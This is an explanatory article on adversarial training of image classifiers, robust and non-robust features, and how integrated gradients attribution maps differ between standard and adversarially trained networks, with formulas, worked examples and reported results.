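# Integrated gradients as a test of whether robust image classifiers use features people can recognise

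## What does it mean to say that a robust classifier uses features people can recognise?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters on labelled pictures until the network produces the right labels. These networks are accurate, but someone who knows the network can change the label it gives by altering a picture so slightly that no person sees a difference. The main remedy, adversarial training, produces networks that resist such alterations. As a side effect, these networks also seem to base their decisions on things people can see, such as eyes and hair. Integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among the pixels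 of an image, offers one way to check this.

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The layers of the network turn these into a shorter list of numbers, the representation, and the last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of that list. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. An attribution map explains an output with a grid the same size as the image that holds one score per pixel. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, allows either the logit or the probability as the output to explain. The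 choice matters because a pixel can raise the probability of "cat" merely by lowering the logit for "dog".

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an altered image *x′*, within a small distance ε of the original *x*, that the network labels differently from *x* although a person would give both the same label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a tiny change to many.

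The usual way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss *L*, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label *y*. The ℓ∞ version goes like this:

1. Start at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
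4. Pull back to the limit any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value (the "projection").
5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to take a pixel to its limit, and the other six let the search revise the change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, so measured "robust accuracy" is always accuracy against the attacks tried.

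Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Standard training picks parameters θ that make the average loss on ordinary images small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum for the current network. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and PGD attacks the updated network with the next batch. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their standard network labelled 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly, 4.49% under attack at a budget of 0.25, and none at 0.5. The adversarially trained network was about four points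 less accurate on unaltered images but much more robust, scoring 90.83%, 82.48% and 70.90% on the same three tests.

### Robust and non-robust features

Why are standard networks so fragile in the first place? Ilyas and colleagues proposed that they pick up patterns that really do predict the label, but that a tiny change can reverse. Their definitions use a two-class problem with labels *y* = +1 and −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

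$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0 is a non-robust feature. Suppose that every cat picture in a dataset had a faint checkerboard added to it, which raised the brightness by two steps on the white squares and lowered it by two on the black, and that every dog picture had the reverse. A network could predict the label perfectly from the checkerboard, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 4/255 would be just enough to turn one checkerboard into the other, and it would leave the cat's ears recognisable.

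These definitions do not mention people. The claim that non-robust features are invisible or meaningless to people is separate, though writers often include it in the term's meaning. For example, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, describe such features from the outset as patterns that people cannot interpret. But a feature's robustness does not always match how people judge it. A grassy background is visible and survives any small budget, yet few people would accept it as a reason to call an animal a cow. People can also recognise some of what fools networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

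Ilyas and colleagues backed their proposal with two experiments that changed the training images and left the training procedure alone.

The first experiment aimed to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and one of its training images. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen image over 1,000 steps until the network's representation of it matched that of the training image. They added the result to a new training set under the original training image's label. In principle, the new image contains whatever the robust network responds to, and everything else in it comes from an unrelated picture. A fresh network given only standard training on these images reached 85.40% accuracy on ordinary test images. Under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 48.20%, ten times that of a standard network. When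 the researchers built the set from a standard network instead, accuracy on ordinary images was about the same (87.68%), but accuracy under attack was only 0.82%.

For the second experiment, they made training sets in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They took each image, chose a wrong label, and used PGD on a standard network to find a small change that made the network predict that label. They then stored the altered image under the wrong label. The resulting sets look entirely mislabelled to a person. Networks trained on them still classified ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images with 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were random, and with 43.7% when every class took the label of the next class in the list.

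The lower of these numbers is more impressive. With shifted labels, every dog picture in the training set is labelled "frog", and the pictures labelled "dog" show deer with a little added noise. A network that learned from the visible animals would classify a new dog as a frog, but these networks gave the shifted answer only 16.2% of the time. When the noise came from an adversarially trained network, they gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8% of the time. So a standard network can learn to recognise dogs from something in the noise, and will even rely on that more than on the visible animal.

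### What later work confirmed and revised

The result with mislabelled images has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Mouton and colleagues ran the random-label version on five sets of medical images and beat chance on all of them. They reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%.

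Some of the accuracy with random labels must come from faint robust cues that leak into the perturbations. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the same kind of data using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this figure with a total of 88%, which comes from a different dataset. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, which makes the leak look much larger. With shifted labels, the same test gave 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the leak does not undermine that version of the experiment.

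Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example either. Nakkiran searched for changes to images that fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starts. The search succeeded 98.6% of the time. The resulting images fooled a newly trained network in 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for images made with ordinary PGD, and a network trained on them with shifted labels learned almost nothing about the real classes. These adversarial examples seem to come from defects in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability. Nakkiran also criticised the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on every real image, so the label "non-robust" depends on which functions one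 is willing to count as features.

The evidence from the stripped training set has held up less well. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on it keeps 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training keeps 61.6%. When they used that network to generate another set of images, the results resembled the set built from a standard network. They explain this by proposing that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, which standard training learns again. If so, nobody can tell from the images alone which features a network will use.

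In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that non-robust features are "real" features at all. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using one method that learns from labels and three that don't. They then compared the accuracy with what the same method achieves on ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on robust features kept 0.791 of the usual accuracy on CIFAR-10, and those trained on non-robust features kept 0.307. This shows that non-robust features are of little use outside training with labels, but they are no less important to classifiers, which are nearly always trained with labels.

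Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that the fragility comes from how networks store concepts. They use "feature" differently, to mean a direction in the network's internal activations that represents a concept. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most concepts are absent from most images, the network can fit in many more directions that are almost at right angles, with some crosstalk between them. This packing, called superposition, causes little crosstalk on ordinary images. However, an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once, each by a negligible amount, until their combined effect overwhelms the feature that decides the label.

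In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, ResNet18, they could show only that robust versions have activations that are easier to break down into a few active features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Nobody can yet directly control the amount of superposition in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues get closer by narrowing the layer before the output. In their toy task, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example once there were as many dimensions as classes. In vision transformers (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when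 it had ten (0.16), and attacks still succeeded at ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

According to Ilyas and colleagues' account, adversarial training makes a network drop one set of patterns and rely on another. If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, the network might instead keep much the same concepts and store them with less overlap. Stevinson and colleagues say that the same feature could be robust or brittle depending on how the network encodes it. Cleaner attribution maps would be consistent with either explanation.

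### Three readings of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that an adversarially trained network relies more on perceptually meaningful features than a standard network does. A feature is perceptually meaningful if a person can see it and would accept it as a reason for the label. People who say they have evidence for this hypothesis interpret it in at least three different ways.

One possible meaning is that the attribution map looks like the object. Mouton and colleagues rely on this meaning when they show maps for a kidney scan, where the robust network's scores are concentrated on the relevant anatomy and the standard network's look like noise. Resemblance is the easiest thing to check, but also the easiest to get wrong. Nielsen and colleagues warn that visual inspection may not be a reliable way to judge a map, and there is no correct map to compare it with. Integrated gradients also multiply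 each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the image and a reference image, so the object's outlines in the map can come from the image itself rather than from the network's gradients.

Another meaning is that the credit falls on a region people would name, such as the eyes. A 2023 face-recognition study measured the share of credit in such regions instead of judging it by eye. But one region can have many properties. The pixels of an eye carry its shape and colour, as well as any faint texture a standard network has learned to exploit there, so the eye would receive credit whichever of these the network used.

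The remaining reading is response, meaning that the classifier's output changes when somebody changes a visible property, for example by lengthening the hair or closing the eyes. This is a claim about the network, and its truth does not depend on any attribution map.

Evidence about location, appearance or response is not evidence about the other two. Speckle with no recognisable shape can fall entirely inside the outline of a face, which gives a perfect score for location and none for appearance. A map can clearly show a pair of eyes even if closing them would barely change the network's output. Closing the eyes may also change a standard network's output a lot while its map remains unrecognisable, because the network uses both the eyes and many faint patterns elsewhere. The experiments with mislabelled images provide evidence about response, since they test what networks do when the visible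 content and the faint patterns disagree. However, they compare one whole class of patterns with another, so they don't show whether a robust network given a face uses the eyes, the hair or the wall behind.

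## How do integrated gradients divide a prediction among pixels?

The simplest way to score pixels is to take the gradient of the network's output with respect to each of them. This works if the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, because each pixel's gradient is then its weight, and the weight times the pixel's value is what the pixel adds to the sum. But a neural network's output can saturate, or level off. Once a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, making the ears a little clearer barely raises that probability. The gradient at the ears is then close to zero, even if the ears are the reason for the label.

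A toy network with only two pixels has the same problem. Its output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

so the output equals the total brightness of the two pixels until the total reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. Take the image (1.5, 0.5). Its total brightness is 2, well into the flat part, so a small change to either pixel has no effect and both gradients are zero. Yet a black image (0, 0) has an output of 0 and this image has an output of 1, so the pixels clearly made a difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a one-pixel version of this function to argue against the plain gradient, and proposed integrated gradients as the remedy.

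### The formula

Integrated gradients start from a reference image called the baseline, which is usually black, and let the real image fade in. They average each pixel's gradient over the whole fade, which includes the part where the output is still rising:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the image, *x′* is the baseline, *i* labels one colour value of one pixel, and *F* is the output to explain. As α goes from 0 to 1, *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the point at α = 0.3 is the image at 30% of its brightness. The fraction is the gradient at each point, and the integral from 0 to 1 is its average along the line. The score is this average gradient times the difference between the colour value and its baseline value.

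In the two-pixel example, the image at stage α is (1.5α, 0.5α), with a total brightness of 2α. Both gradients are 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards, so both average 0.5. The first pixel gets 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They sum to 1, the whole rise in the output.

The function treats the two pixels identically, and their gradients are equal everywhere. The first pixel gets three times the credit only because it is three times as bright. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a general formula for one-layer networks, whose output is some function *H* of a weighted sum *w · x*:

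$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \left[H(w \cdot x) - H(w \cdot x')\right] \frac{w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)}{w \cdot (x - x')}$$

The shape of *H* affects only the total to be divided. Each pixel's share of that total is its share of the change in the weighted sum, so saturation does not affect the shares. A deep network has no such simple formula, because its gradients change along the path from the baseline to the image. But each pixel's score is still multiplied by its difference in brightness from the baseline, (*x_i* − *x′_i*), so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this is awkward when the baseline is black and the network has to recognise a blackbird from its black feathers.

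### Running the computation

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so programs replace it with a sum over *m* evenly spaced steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the output *F*, normally the probability or the logit of the class the network predicts.
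2. Choose the baseline *x′*.
3. Choose the number of steps *m* and create the *m* images along the line.
4. Compute the gradient of *F* with respect to every colour value of each image.
5. Average the gradients over the *m* images, and multiply each average by the difference between image and baseline.
6. Add up the red, green and blue scores of each pixel.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, the first five steps give 3,072 scores and the last one reduces them to a map of 1,024.

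Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability of the top class, whereas Bhusal and colleagues, who compare standard and adversarially trained networks, explain its logit. For the baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than its difference from another score. The baseline should also have nothing in it, which is the argument for using a black image. If someone added an adversarial perturbation to a photo of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and then used that photo as the baseline, traces of the microscope might turn up in the map for an elephant.

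A score is negative when moving a colour value away from the baseline lowers the output. In a map Sundararajan and colleagues show for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, lesions have positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside. The researchers take this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. Signs also matter when adding up a pixel's colour scores. A pixel that scores +0.3 in red and −0.3 in blue has a sum of zero and disappears from the map. Adding absolute values would give it 0.6, but would not preserve the total as the signed sum does.

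### Why the scores add up

The scores always sum to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it follows from ordinary calculus. Let *g*(α) be the network's output at stage α of the fade, so that *g*(0) = *F*(*x′*) and *g*(1) = *F*(*x*). As α grows, every colour value changes at the constant rate *x_i* − *x′_i*. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of all these rates, each times its gradient:

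$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side term by term gives the integrated gradients. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, applied to the straight line from baseline to image. The same argument works for any smooth curve between them.

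The functions inside networks have kinks, such as the one in max(0, *z*), where no gradient exists. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that it isn't enough for the gradient to exist almost everywhere, as Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed. For example, Cantor's staircase is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas's corrected proof adds two conditions. The change in output must never exceed some fixed multiple of the change in input, which holds for common networks, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the image. The second condition fails for the function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a black baseline and two equally bright pixels, because the line runs exactly along the kink, and integrated gradients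 are then undefined.

### What the axioms single out

Many ways of dividing a prediction among pixels satisfy completeness. In the two-pixel example, suppose the first pixel brightens fully before the second starts. This alone raises the output to 1, so the first pixel gets all the credit. In the opposite order, each pixel gets 0.5. Both divisions add up to 1, just as 0.75 and 0.25 do.

Sundararajan and colleagues narrowed the choice with axioms, properties that any sensible attribution method should have. If the image and baseline differ in a single pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel must get some credit, a requirement the plain gradient fails. A pixel that never affects the output must get no credit. Two networks that give the same output for every input must have the same maps, even if they differ internally. If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs,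 its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps. If swapping two pixels never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that these axioms, together with completeness, leave integrated gradients as the only method that follows a single path, but both halves of the claim were wrong as stated. They borrowed part of the proof from economists, who use the same mathematics to divide the cost of a shared project among its users.

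The first half was that only "path methods" satisfy the axioms other than symmetry. A path method integrates gradients along a curve on which every pixel moves from its baseline value to its final value without reversing. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem from economics covers only costs that never fall when someone asks for more. A class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and in that case methods that use curves on which pixels double back also satisfy the axioms. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no pixel may have a negative score if moving pixels towards their final values can never lower the output. With this axiom added, the methods that qualify are exactly the path methods and averages of them.

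The second half of the claim, that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable pixels equally, is false. The equal-treatment axiom applies only to pixels with matching values, so it doesn't apply to the two-pixel example, where the values are 1.5 and 0.5. Lerma and Lucas gave a path that is straight when the values match and curved otherwise, and it satisfies the axiom. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that its path method also satisfies the axiom.

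Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. One set requires that credit not depend on units, so a temperature should get the same credit whether it is measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Among methods that follow a single steady path, only the straight line satisfies both this and the symmetry axiom. Another set includes proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input gets credit in proportion to its size. This rule gives the two pixels 0.75 and 0.25. It seems fair for investors, since someone who puts in three times the money should get three times the payout. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning, and it is hard to see why a pixel should get more credit just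 for being brighter.

Methods that average over several paths are a serious alternative to integrated gradients. The Shapley-Shubik method switches pixels from baseline to image one at a time and averages over every possible order. It agrees with integrated gradients on the two-pixel example, but not on min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3). There, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first pixel, which is smaller throughout the path, whereas Shapley-Shubik splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their stronger objection is that averaging over every order is impractical, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. None of these axioms concerns what a person can recognise in an image, so they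 give no reason to expect the credited pixels to form an eye or an ear.

### Too few steps

With five steps, the sample points in the two-pixel example are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The output is still rising at only the first two, so the average gradient comes out as 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the scores as 0.6 and 0.2. The scores sum to 0.8 instead of 1. This shortfall, called the completeness gap, makes the error detectable even when the correct scores are unknown. With 25 steps, the gap shrinks to 0.04.

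Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its target, and they advise checking the gap and adding steps if it is larger. Large networks can need many steps. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap for the image network InceptionV3 on about 40,000 ImageNet photos. The average gap was 71% of the target at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128. They reduced the 16-step gap to 40% by placing the steps closer together where the gradients change fastest.

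A small gap doesn't guarantee an accurate map, because errors of +0.1 on one pixel and −0.1 on another cancel in the sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured the errors in approximate scores for three CIFAR-10 networks by comparing them with exact scores. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece, so the integral can be computed exactly by finding every point where the line passes from one piece to the next. Ordinary approximations with enough steps to pass the completeness check were still off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average. Getting reliably within 5% of the exact scores took an average of about 137, 150 and 269 steps. Giving the first and last sample points half weight (the trapezoidal rule) cut this to about 92, 92 and 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps.

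Numerical error could bias a comparison between standard and robust networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change to an image. They measured this close to test images, not on the long line from a black baseline. If it holds there too, the same number of steps will give a less accurate map for the standard network than for the robust one, and some of the extra speckle in the standard network's map will be numerical error. Anyone comparing the two should therefore add steps until both maps stop changing.

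However, more steps won't remove all the speckle. *IDGI* (2023) traces some of it to multiplying the gradient by the path segment at every step. Part of each segment lies in a direction that leaves the output unchanged, but that part can still contribute nonzero products at individual pixels. These products cancel when summed over all pixels, but they still appear in the map.

### Other paths

With a black baseline, the straight line passes through very dark copies of the image, and with a baseline of random noise, it passes through blends of the image and the noise. Networks are trained on few such images, if any, so their gradients there may have little to do with how they handle normal photos. The average still counts every point on the line equally. In the two-pixel example, all the credit comes from images at less than half brightness. Swain and Singhi found that InceptionV3's gradients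 changed fastest at about a tenth of full brightness.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, have a different complaint about the straight line. It brings in fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, and since networks are very sensitive to fine texture, erratic gradients pile up from the start. Their own path breaks the difference between image and baseline into components and adds the largest ones first, so that broad structure appears before detail. They compared it with earlier alternatives by adding pixels to an image in order of attribution, then removing them in the same order, and tracking the network's confidence. The score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better. On ImageNet they found:

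| Method | How the image appears | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | All pixels at the same rate | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | Pixels with small gradients first | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | From blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Manifold | Through realistic images made by a second network | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Spectral | Large components before small ones | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

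The manifold method, which is designed to keep every picture on the path realistic, scored no better than the straight line. The methods that improved the score avoid large gradients or hold back fine detail. By this measure, unrealistic pictures don't seem to be the main problem with the straight line, although the second network may also have produced poor images. Kim and colleagues caution that neither a well-motivated path nor the straight line guarantees a map that is faithful to the network.

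Some variants have drawbacks. Guided integrated gradients satisfy completeness in theory, but Swain and Singhi measured a gap of 79% at 16 steps and 61% at 128, perhaps because the path changes with the number of steps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line and averages over baselines placed along it. Its scores therefore add up to the output at the image minus an average of the outputs along the line, rather than minus the output at a single baseline.

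The original straight-line path has an advantage for comparing a standard network with a robust one because both networks receive the same series of images. The guided path depends on each network's gradients, so two guided maps can differ because the paths differed. The spectral path is the same for both networks, but it is designed to reduce the response to fine detail. If standard networks rely on faint patterns, some of the speckle it removes may be evidence of that reliance, which the comparison is meant to detect.

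## How do the maps of adversarially trained and standard networks differ?

Researchers saw the difference in plain gradients before anyone measured it with integrated gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted how fast the loss changes with each pixel. For standard networks the plots looked like noise, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other things a person would notice in the picture. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) measured how closely the maps resembled the picture. Zhang and Zhu found in the same year that robust networks rely more on shape, which Bhusal and colleagues note can give the networks' maps more structure.

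Etmann and colleagues call their number alignment. It compares the image *x* with the gradient of the predicted class's score Ψ:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x) \rangle|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|}$$

The numerator of the alignment is the absolute value of the sum, over all pixels, of brightness times gradient. Dividing by the gradient's length leaves only its direction, so for a given image the alignment is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image or its negative. Etmann and colleagues penalised large loss gradients during training instead of using adversarial training, and varied the penalty to get networks of different robustness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the median alignment rose with the median size of the change needed to fool the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off.

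Alignment is a rough measure of recognisability. A black pixel adds nothing to the numerator, even if the network rightly uses the absence of a stroke there as evidence for a digit. Etmann and colleagues also point out that alignment depends on how the image encodes colour. A gradient that reproduced both the bird and the background would score higher than one that showed only the bird.

Randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of the image, can also produce such gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) adjusted the pixels of a picture to raise the score of a chosen class. With a standard network, this usually gives a grainy version of the original picture, but with a smoothed classifier the result looked like the chosen class, as it does with adversarially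 trained networks.

More robustness doesn't always bring more resemblance, though. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares networks' gradients with an estimate of the direction in which a picture would become more typical of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, under three ways of training for robustness, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, the most robust networks lost both accuracy and similarity. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, cautions that claims about alignment with human perception rest mostly on looking at visualisations, and that settling them would take experiments with people.

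### Credit on fewer pixels

For integrated gradients, the most common measurement is how unevenly a map spreads its credit. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, does this with one number. Take the absolute scores of all *d* pixels and sort them from smallest to largest, *a*₁ to *a_d*. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

Four pixels with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an index of 0. Scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4 give 0.31. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. With thousands of pixels, the maximum is very close to 1. If a fraction *p* of the pixels split all the credit equally, the index is 1 − *p*, so a map with an index of 0.9 is as uneven as one that splits all the credit equally among a tenth of its pixels.

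Doubling every score or shuffling the pixels doesn't change the index. A map that highlights a beak therefore has the same measured concentration as a map with the same scores scattered at random.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured the index for integrated gradients on three image datasets. MNIST pictures are mostly black, so even a standard network produces concentrated maps for them. The researchers therefore report the gain in the index over the standard network. Adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 on MNIST, 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.8%, 4.7% and 0.57% respectively. With DeepSHAP, another attribution method, the gains were 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, so the effect doesn't come from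 the integrated gradients formula alone.

Chalasani and colleagues also tested whether simplifying the network through ℓ1-regularised training has the same effect. This method adds to the loss a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to zero. On the three image datasets, the gains were only 0.004, 0.008 and 0.022, and accuracy fell by 0.4%, 3.4% and 1.51%. On two tasks without images, the method nearly matched adversarial training. Both methods gained 0.06 on classifying mushrooms, and ℓ1 regularisation gained 0.15 on detecting spam, against 0.17 for adversarial training. The classifiers for these two tasks had a single layer, where an input whose weight is zero gets no credit. In a deep network, a pixel can still affect the output through other weights if some are zero.

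Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, and Bhusal and colleagues report the index itself. All the robust networks here trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and each pair of numbers gives the standard network first:

| Dataset | Budget | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5/255 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.54 → 0.74 | Bhusal and colleagues |
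| CIFAR-10 | 25.5/255 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.49 → 0.68 | Bhusal and colleagues |
| ImageNette | 1/255 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.53 | Bhusal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.611 → 0.672 | 0.530 → 0.666 | Chen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 8/255 | 0.609 → 0.650 | 0.501 → 0.578 | Chen and colleagues |
| ImageNet-100 | 8/255 | 0.633 → 0.936 | 0.544 → 0.933 | Chen and colleagues |

Adversarial training raised the index in every row. The gain is usually smaller for integrated gradients than for the plain gradient, because a black baseline already keeps the attributions of dark pixels near zero in the standard network's maps. The two networks' integrated gradients maps therefore usually differ less than the striking pictures of plain gradients suggest.

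ImageNet-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, stands out. A map with an index of 0.633 is as uneven as one that splits its credit equally among 37% of the pixels, and an index of 0.936 corresponds to 6%. The budget can't be the whole reason, since the CIFAR-100 network was trained with the same budget and has the same design. Chen and colleagues suspect that image size contributes. Shrinking a photo to 32 by 32 pixels merges neighbouring pixels and removes any inequality among them.

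Another of their measurements fits this idea. They divided each map into square blocks, 16 pixels wide for ImageNet-100 and 4 for CIFAR-100, added up the scores in each block and computed the index of the totals. For integrated gradients, this regional index rose from 0.285 in the standard network to 0.382 in the robust one on ImageNet-100, and from 0.304 to 0.377 on CIFAR-100. The two gains are about the same size, although the gain in the ordinary index was five times larger on ImageNet-100. By the earlier conversion, the credit on ImageNet-100 went from an equivalent of 72% of the blocks to 62%. Most of the concentration is therefore within blocks. In the robust network, credit goes to far fewer pixels, but they are spread over nearly as much of the picture.

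A test that counts the credit inside a region such as an eye could miss a complete change in the map within that region, because the region's share of the credit might barely change. The regional index rose more for plain gradients, from 0.328 to 0.565 on ImageNet-100, so their credit was concentrated in fewer places.

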